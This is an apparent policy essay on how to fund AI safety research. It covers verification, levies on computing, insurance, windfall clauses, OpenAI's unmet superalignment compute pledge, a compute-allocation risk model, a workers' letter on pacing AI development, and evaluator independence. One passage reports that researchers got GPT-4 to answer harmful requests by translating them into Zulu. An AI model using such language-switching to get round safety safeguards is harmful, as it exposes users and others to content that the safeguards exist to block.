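Part of the money would go to basic safety research and part to *verification*, meaning ways for a state to check a developer's claims without seeing its secrets. For example, a government might confirm that a company ran a safety test without getting a copy of the model. States might later use such methods to check each other's claims, including how large a model they are training. Possible tools include outside audits, tamper-resistant software records and devices built into AI chips.

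The need for verification is the best argument for an international fund. The United States could pay for all the alignment research it wanted by itself, but China would have little reason to trust an inspection method that only Americans had designed and tested. Researchers from both countries would have to try to break it. IDAIS notes that mutually trusted verification methods have let states commit to international agreements before, despite geopolitical tensions.

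The statement is less clear about who should pay. One passage lists a wide range of governments and philanthropists as funders, to keep the research independent. Another also includes corporations among those who would make the funds possible. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the organisers' account of the meeting, mentions only governments and philanthropists. Company money need not compromise the research if companies must pay and have no say in who receives the money, but a voluntary gift could if the company can withdraw it after an embarrassing result.

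IDAIS also asks states to cooperate on safety separately from their rivalry over AI capabilities. That separation will be easier for incident reporting than for research that advances both safety and capabilities. Former heads of state and other policy experts joined the later part of the meeting, but the statement has no legal force and does not commit any government to fund safety research.

### Duties by type of actor

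The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) divides responsibility among several groups. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, with contributors from universities and from companies including Alibaba and Tencent.

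Under the framework, governments make the rules, test and certify high-risk systems, and monitor them throughout their life cycle. International organisations set standards, check whether states keep their commitments, and help states with less technical capacity. Companies that develop AI build safety into the design, while companies that use it assess the risks of each application. Research institutions test frontier systems independently and forecast long-term risks. Civil society and the public monitor the other groups.

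The framework's list of government duties does not include funding safety research. This is a serious gap, because the framework expects research institutions to be independent and warns that commercial pressure threatens their independence. A university laboratory that relies on an AI company for money and computing power can hardly examine that company independently. States that want independent examiners have to fund them or make someone else pay without giving the payer control over them.

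Dividing responsibility among many groups can also let the most powerful ones avoid it. Blomquist and colleagues warn that treating safety as everyone's concern must not make leading developers, or the states with the most influence over them, less accountable. The World Internet Conference similarly proposes that technologically leading developers take responsibility for assessing frontier models, while the people affected keep a right to supervise.

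Its list omits foundations. They don't govern a population, so they have no general duty to protect one, but the benefit principle applies to some of them. A foundation that owns a large part of an AI company gets richer as the company sells more AI, so it has a stronger duty to pay for safety research than a foundation whose money came from department stores. Foundations are also well placed to fund research that a government might prefer not to see, such as a study of its own surveillance systems. Their gifts don't release states from their duties, because a foundation's board can change its priorities at any time.

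International bodies can spend only what others give them. They owe their members fair decisions about grants and their readers honest results. The United Nations has set up an independent scientific panel on AI, and the World Internet Conference wants the panel to help identify new risks and explain them to the public. The panel assesses existing research, like the climate panel that inspired the idea, and doesn't pay for new studies, so someone else would still have to fund the research it assesses.

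### What poorer states should receive

Most countries have had little part in these decisions. According to United Nations figures cited by the World Internet Conference, only seven of 193 member states had joined all seven main international initiatives on AI governance, and 118 had joined none. Africa has less than 1 per cent of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Relative to income per head, AI chips cost African countries 10 to 30 times as much as they cost developed ones.

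Free access to safety methods would help, but a country also needs people who can use them. Testers in other countries may miss local problems. In 2023 researchers at Brown University got OpenAI's GPT-4 to answer harmful requests by translating them into languages such as Zulu, because its safeguards worked much better in English. A health ministry that wants to use a chatbot in Zulu needs testers who speak the language.

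This need not be expensive. One per cent of a $10 billion fund would be $100 million a year, or $2 million for each of 50 poorer countries. If a tester or security specialist cost $100,000 a year with equipment, each country could employ 20.

The World Internet Conference proposes AI development funds at the World Bank and regional banks, special bonds, and debt relief for countries that meet technical targets. Much of this would pay for computing centres and training, which could speed up development but wouldn't necessarily make AI safer. Donors should therefore keep safety money separate, or a new data centre could use up the whole budget. They also shouldn't require poor countries to meet costly safety rules before using AI for ordinary purposes such as crop advice. Blomquist and colleagues warn that such requirements could slow poverty reduction.

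Poorer states should also have votes on the fund's spending, as they do in the Montreal Protocol's fund. Otherwise, the states that host the frontier companies would decide which dangers to study, and people in other countries would bear the risk of dangers that went unstudied.

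## What should AI companies pay, and by what means?

Frontier AI companies create much of the risk that safety research tries to reduce, and they earn income from the systems that pose it. That is a simple reason to make them pay for the research. It is harder to find a way to charge them that they can't easily evade and that doesn't give them control of the findings.

### Those who create the risk

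If a factory pollutes a river, the people downstream bear part of the cost of its products. Making the owner pay is fairer to them and can give the owner a reason to pollute less. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, applies this reasoning to AI. It recommends clearer liability, insurance and disclosure rules so that companies bear more of the costs of unsafe systems.

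A payment makes companies more careful only if it depends on how careful they are. Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion a year on AI, and one is ten times as likely as the other to cause a disaster. A 1 per cent levy on that spending would cost each company $100 million. It would raise money for research, but neither company could reduce its bill by taking precautions. A charge that rose with the risk would reward caution, but there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. A flat levy is therefore the more practical way to start, and governments would still need safety rules alongside it.

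Some companies will pass the cost on to customers through higher prices, but that is fairer than charging taxpayers who never use the product. A company whose customers can switch to a free open-weight model can't raise its prices much, so its owners will bear more of the cost.

A levy on sales would miss AI that a company uses only internally, and might encourage the company to keep its strongest models to itself. CNAS points out that internal use is less transparent and creates risks that governments find hard to manage. A levy should therefore apply to all the computing power a company uses.

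Companies also object that those that spend more on safety will fall behind, a problem that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes in its title. If one company moves a third of a $9 billion research budget to safety, it has $6 billion left for capability research while its rivals still have $9 billion. If they all do it, each has $6 billion and none falls behind. This is a good objection to relying on voluntary spending, but it supports a rule that binds every company.

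A US rule requiring AI companies to pay for safety research wouldn't bind foreign rivals. CNAS warns that pausing American progress until all the risks are resolved could damage the country's position. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slower American progress would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. This is reassuring about a modest levy, which would shrink the American lead only slightly, but during a long pause Chinese researchers could still catch up through their own work.

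The third objection is that whoever pays for research may influence it. How serious this is depends on who chooses the projects.

### Five ways to collect the money

| Means | Who pays | Who chooses the research | An easy way to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of research budgets | The company | The company | Label capability research as safety research |
| Tax on chips or computing | Chip buyers and, in part, their customers | A government or public fund | Build data centres where there is no tax |
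| Compulsory insurance | Developers, through premiums | The insurer | Hide near misses from the insurer |
| Windfall clause | Owners of an extremely profitable company | Whoever the clause names | Keep reported profits low |
| Voluntary pledge | The company | The company | Break the pledge |

In the best-known proposal for a fixed share, published in *Science* in 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. According to Gan, Anthropic estimates that about 6 per cent of its research computing went to safety in one week of 2026, though staff had to label the work as best they could. A third would be more than five times that share.

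The choice of a third reflects a judgment that safety deserves a weight comparable to capability, and no calculation shows that it is the right share. Spending the money in-house has a real advantage, because a company's own researchers can study its strongest models directly. But a regulator would have to decide what counts as safety research while knowing far less about each project than the company.

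AI Futures Project suggests avoiding most of these decisions by making companies publish the work. Companies would have to use perhaps 25 per cent of their computing for safety research and release the results and the code, with limited exceptions. A company that used this computing for capability research instead would pay the whole cost, and its rivals would get the benefit.

The requirement would start at about 5 per cent, low enough that little would be lost if companies wasted it, and rise if it produced useful safety work. But a company may keep its best methods out of experiments it has to publish, making those experiments less relevant to its real systems. AI Futures Project would therefore let researchers ask outside auditors for permission to withhold more.

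A tax on chips would leave the choice of research to a public body. The economist Jones ends the paper estimating how much safety research is worth by asking whether such a tax should fund it. If companies spent $300 billion a year on AI chips, a 1 per cent tax would raise $3 billion, well above the $1.75 billion that six large funders expect to give in 2026. Only a few companies design the most advanced chips, so a government could collect the tax from them rather than from every user.

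A hospital would pay the same 1 per cent tax on its chips as a reckless developer, unless the law exempted some buyers. Companies could also move their data centres abroad, though a tax that small would hardly justify the move. A government might spend the money on something other than safety research, so the law should assign it to an independent research fund.

Insurance could reward caution more directly. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when an insurer can act as a private regulator.

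An insurer can charge risky developers more, inspect them, refuse to cover them or fund safety research itself. Insured companies may take less care because somebody else will pay for the damage, but Trout argues that insurers can more than offset this effect, especially for rare catastrophes, which ordinary market pressure does little to prevent. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but says the company did not finance the article.

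Trout thinks this would not happen without a carefully designed legal requirement. The requirement would cover catastrophic risks instead of routine ones, and would encourage the largest developers to form a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. A developer could not meet the requirement by insuring itself through its own subsidiary.

A mutual would have a better reason to fund research than any of its members. In the earlier example, a way of detecting deception cost one company $50 million and saved it and four rivals $30 million each. No company would pay for it alone, but a mutual that bore the losses of all five would save $150 million.

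Critics of regulation by insurance have found insurers that charged too little to win customers, or that encouraged companies to hide information and meet requirements only on paper. Insurers would also have few past AI disasters on which to base their prices. And no insurer could pay for a disaster that destroyed the economy, let alone one that killed everyone. Insurance is therefore a promising way to fund research on large accidents whose claims insurers could pay, but a weak way to address the worst risks.

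A windfall clause is a company's promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues developed the idea in 2020. A company might promise a fifth of any yearly profits above 1 per cent of world output (currently more than $1 trillion). Companies may agree to this fairly easily, because they owe nothing unless they become enormously rich. But research on controlling a powerful system has to come before the system earns those profits, so a windfall clause is better suited to sharing the gains from AI than to funding safety research.

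Of these means, a levy on computing seems the best way to fund independent research, and a published minimum share seems the best way to increase research inside companies. Both would need to be required by law, judging by the history of the most famous voluntary pledge.

### What became of OpenAI's 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI. It set up a "Superalignment" team to do the work. Less than a year later, both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded it.

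Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, and that its share of computing power never came close to the promised 20 per cent. Tech Brew cites a later New Yorker investigation that put the share at about 1 to 2 per cent, on the company's oldest hardware.

In a 2024 letter to US senators, OpenAI described the 20 per cent as a commitment to AI safety in general, not to that one team. But the original announcement presented the team and the computing power as parts of the same effort. OpenAI may have spent more on safety elsewhere in the company, and outsiders can't check without an account of how it used its chips.

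The wording was ambiguous. According to Quartz, one person told Fortune that OpenAI never settled whether it meant 20 per cent in each of the four years or 5 per cent a year. If the company had 100,000 chips in July 2023, the team would get 20,000 chips a year under the first reading and 5,000 under the second.

The promise also covered only the computing that OpenAI had already secured. If its stock of chips doubled every year, 20 per cent of the 2023 stock would be 1.25 per cent of the total four years later. A useful pledge would specify the share of current computing, the period it covers, who receives the computing and who checks that the company delivers it.

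### Customers or capability research?

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan asks whether customers or capability research should give up the computing power that extra safety research needs.

The model follows one company for 18 months, from AI that can fully automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. At first, 50 per cent of the company's computing goes to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers. Its total computing doubles every six months. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control, and the risk of it at any moment is

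(h + k × speed) × e^(−S).

Here h is the danger of having a system of a given capability in use for a month, and k is the danger of each further step in capability. Speed is how fast capability is rising. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the risk. Extra computing has diminishing returns, so doubling safety's share of computing from 5 to 10 per cent makes safety knowledge grow only about a fifth faster.

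Slowing capability research gives researchers more time to learn before the company reaches each dangerous level, but it also keeps the company at that level for longer. Suppose the company would normally spend two months there at a risk of 5 per cent a month, or about 10 per cent in total. If it slows down and spends three months there, the total falls to about 9 per cent if the extra knowledge cuts the monthly risk to 3 per cent, but rises to about 12 per cent if the monthly risk falls only to 4 per cent.

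In Gan's main scenario, the benefit of extra time is more than five times the harm of longer exposure. Moving a unit of computing to safety research therefore reduces the danger 25 per cent more if the unit comes from capability research than if it comes from serving customers. If safety research were only a tenth as productive, the longer exposure would matter more, and taking computing from capability research would no longer have an advantage.

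On the other side of the comparison, Gan counts the services that customers lose. If the company takes chips from customers, they get less service now. If it takes chips from capability research, better models arrive later, and the company also takes longer to reach the end of the frontier, when it no longer needs those chips for that research.

How much that second delay matters depends on whether customers could use the chips. If they could use all of them, customers' share of the company's computing would rise from 45 to 95 per cent, and the other 5 per cent would stay in safety research. If the chips were unsuitable for serving customers, the customers' share would stay at 45 per cent. The table shows how much danger each source removes for each unit of service lost.

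| Customers' share after the frontier is reached | Computing taken from customers | Computing taken from capability research | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capability research |

Taking computing from customers and taking it from capability research are equally good when the later customer share is 63.5 per cent. Above that share, customers gain so much from an early finish that they lose less by giving up some computing now than by waiting. Below it, a delay harms them less, so capability research should give up the computing.

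Gan then lets customers lose services worth 11.5 per cent of what they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. If the shares stay constant, this allows a safety share of 14.8 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 per cent. It falls to 51 per cent if the company starts with more than a third of its computing in safety research and gradually returns to 5 per cent. Starting high helps because early knowledge protects for longer and customers lose less while the models are weaker. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 per cent, the same approach lowers it to 14 per cent.

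These numbers are outputs of a scenario, not forecasts. The 75 per cent and the 18 months come from AI Futures Project, which gave them "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain. Gan also sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. The model therefore assumes that safety research works, so its results can't be evidence for that.

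It also assumes that the danger ends once the company reaches the frontier, perhaps because an AI still under control could help align its successors. In a variant where the danger continues at full strength, catastrophe remains more than 99 per cent likely even with the extra safety research.

Whether the computing for safety research should come from capability research or from customers depends on how the company already uses its computing. If more than about 63.5 per cent goes to capability research, taking some of that share causes so little delay that the company gives up less than if it took computing from customers, however much they could use later. The starting risk doesn't change the answer, since the threshold is the same at 75 and 25 per cent.

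Anthropic may be in that position. Its filing to list on the stock market implies that at least 73 per cent of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that Anthropic should take the resources for extra safety work from capability research. But the 73 per cent also includes free users and other internal work, so the research share could be below the threshold.

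The model also gives a rough estimate of what customers would lose under the one-third proposal. If capability research kept 50 per cent of the computing, safety would need 25 per cent to make up a third of all research, leaving 25 per cent for customers. By Gan's formula, customers would lose about a quarter of their services over the 18 months. Once the loss exceeds about 30 per cent, taking computing from capability research sacrifices less than taking it from customers, even if customers could later use every chip that capability research freed. A large safety requirement is therefore likely to slow capability research as well.

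A government might not need to know how productive safety research will be before setting the shares. In Gan's tests, a rule that fixed constant shares in advance did almost as well as one chosen with that knowledge. The exception was safety work that also made AI more capable. A regulator that didn't know about this effect in advance would misjudge how much safety research it could afford, which could leave the risk almost 6 percentage points higher than necessary.

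### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Many people at the frontier companies want governments to be able to slow capability research. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,200 of them published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to control the speed of automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

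The letter had more than 1,300 signatories by a later count from IFP, an American think tank. IFP identifies three claims in it: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be seriously risky, and an option to slow down would help. Someone who doubts the first claim can still accept the third, because preparing too early is a much smaller mistake than preparing too late.

The tools would also be useful for funding safety research. A regulator that could see how a company divides its computing could enforce a limit on capability research, a minimum for safety research, or both. The regulator can distinguish training from serving customers fairly easily, but it is much harder to distinguish safety research from capability research. Gan points out that September's White House accord sets no amount of computing for safety and doesn't specify where any extra computing should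 come from.

The letter asks for government support but does not offer company money. Its signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the letter but argues that each company would benefit from moving resources into safety research now.

Even under competition, a company can take some steps alone. Axios reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face attack had forced the company to pause its own model training. A short pause after an embarrassing attack is easier than a permanent cut in the research budget, but it weakens the claim that a company can do nothing until its rivals agree.

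### Who controls the findings

A company can spend generously on safety research and still decide what the public learns from it. Its employees normally need permission to publish, and it has some good reasons to refuse. A paper might show attackers how to get past a safeguard or give rivals a valuable training method. But a company can also refuse because a result is embarrassing, and outsiders can't easily tell why it refused.

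Research grants can limit a company's power over publication. A contract might give the company 60 days to identify trade secrets and security risks, then leave the decision to publish to the researchers or an independent referee. AI Futures Project's proposal goes further by making publication the default and requiring a researcher to justify any exception to an outside auditor. That would be a sensible condition for any research a company counts towards a legal minimum.

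Evaluators have a stronger reason to avoid a company's money, because they test its models and may have to report that the models are dangerous. If an evaluator gets half its income from one company, half its staff could lose their jobs after a harsh report. Even if the evaluator resisted that pressure, readers would have reason to doubt a favourable report. That is a good reason for evaluators to work unpaid, as METR did on the Hugging Face attack.

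An evaluator that refuses payment still isn't fully independent, because it needs the company's permission to examine the models. METR admits that this kind of concern affected parts of its report. A public fund could pay evaluators out of a levy, and a law could require companies to give them access to the models. The auditors that companies are hiring under the White House accord will have neither protection, and each company chooses its own auditor.

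Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

OpenAI said an investigation had found a pattern of misconduct, including clear violations of its rules on sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not publish the details or connect the dismissals to METR.

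The three disputed this in a letter on 8 October. They denied leaking concerns to a news site about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model, and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that it fired him over how he communicated with METR, and added that "talking to METR was my job". Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. According to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

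Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and it may have privacy or legal reasons not to publish the evidence. The three have an interest in defending their reputations. But even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, colleagues who don't know which rule the three broke may decide it is safer to tell an auditor as little as possible.

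That would also make a funding rule harder to enforce. AI Futures Project thinks that if penalties are harsh enough, interviewing whistleblowers might be sufficient to check how a company uses its computing power. Employees will take part only if they know what they may say and the law protects them for saying it. A government that requires companies to spend a share of their computing power on safety should therefore give their staff a written right to speak to the auditors, and let someone outside the company decide disputes about confidential information.
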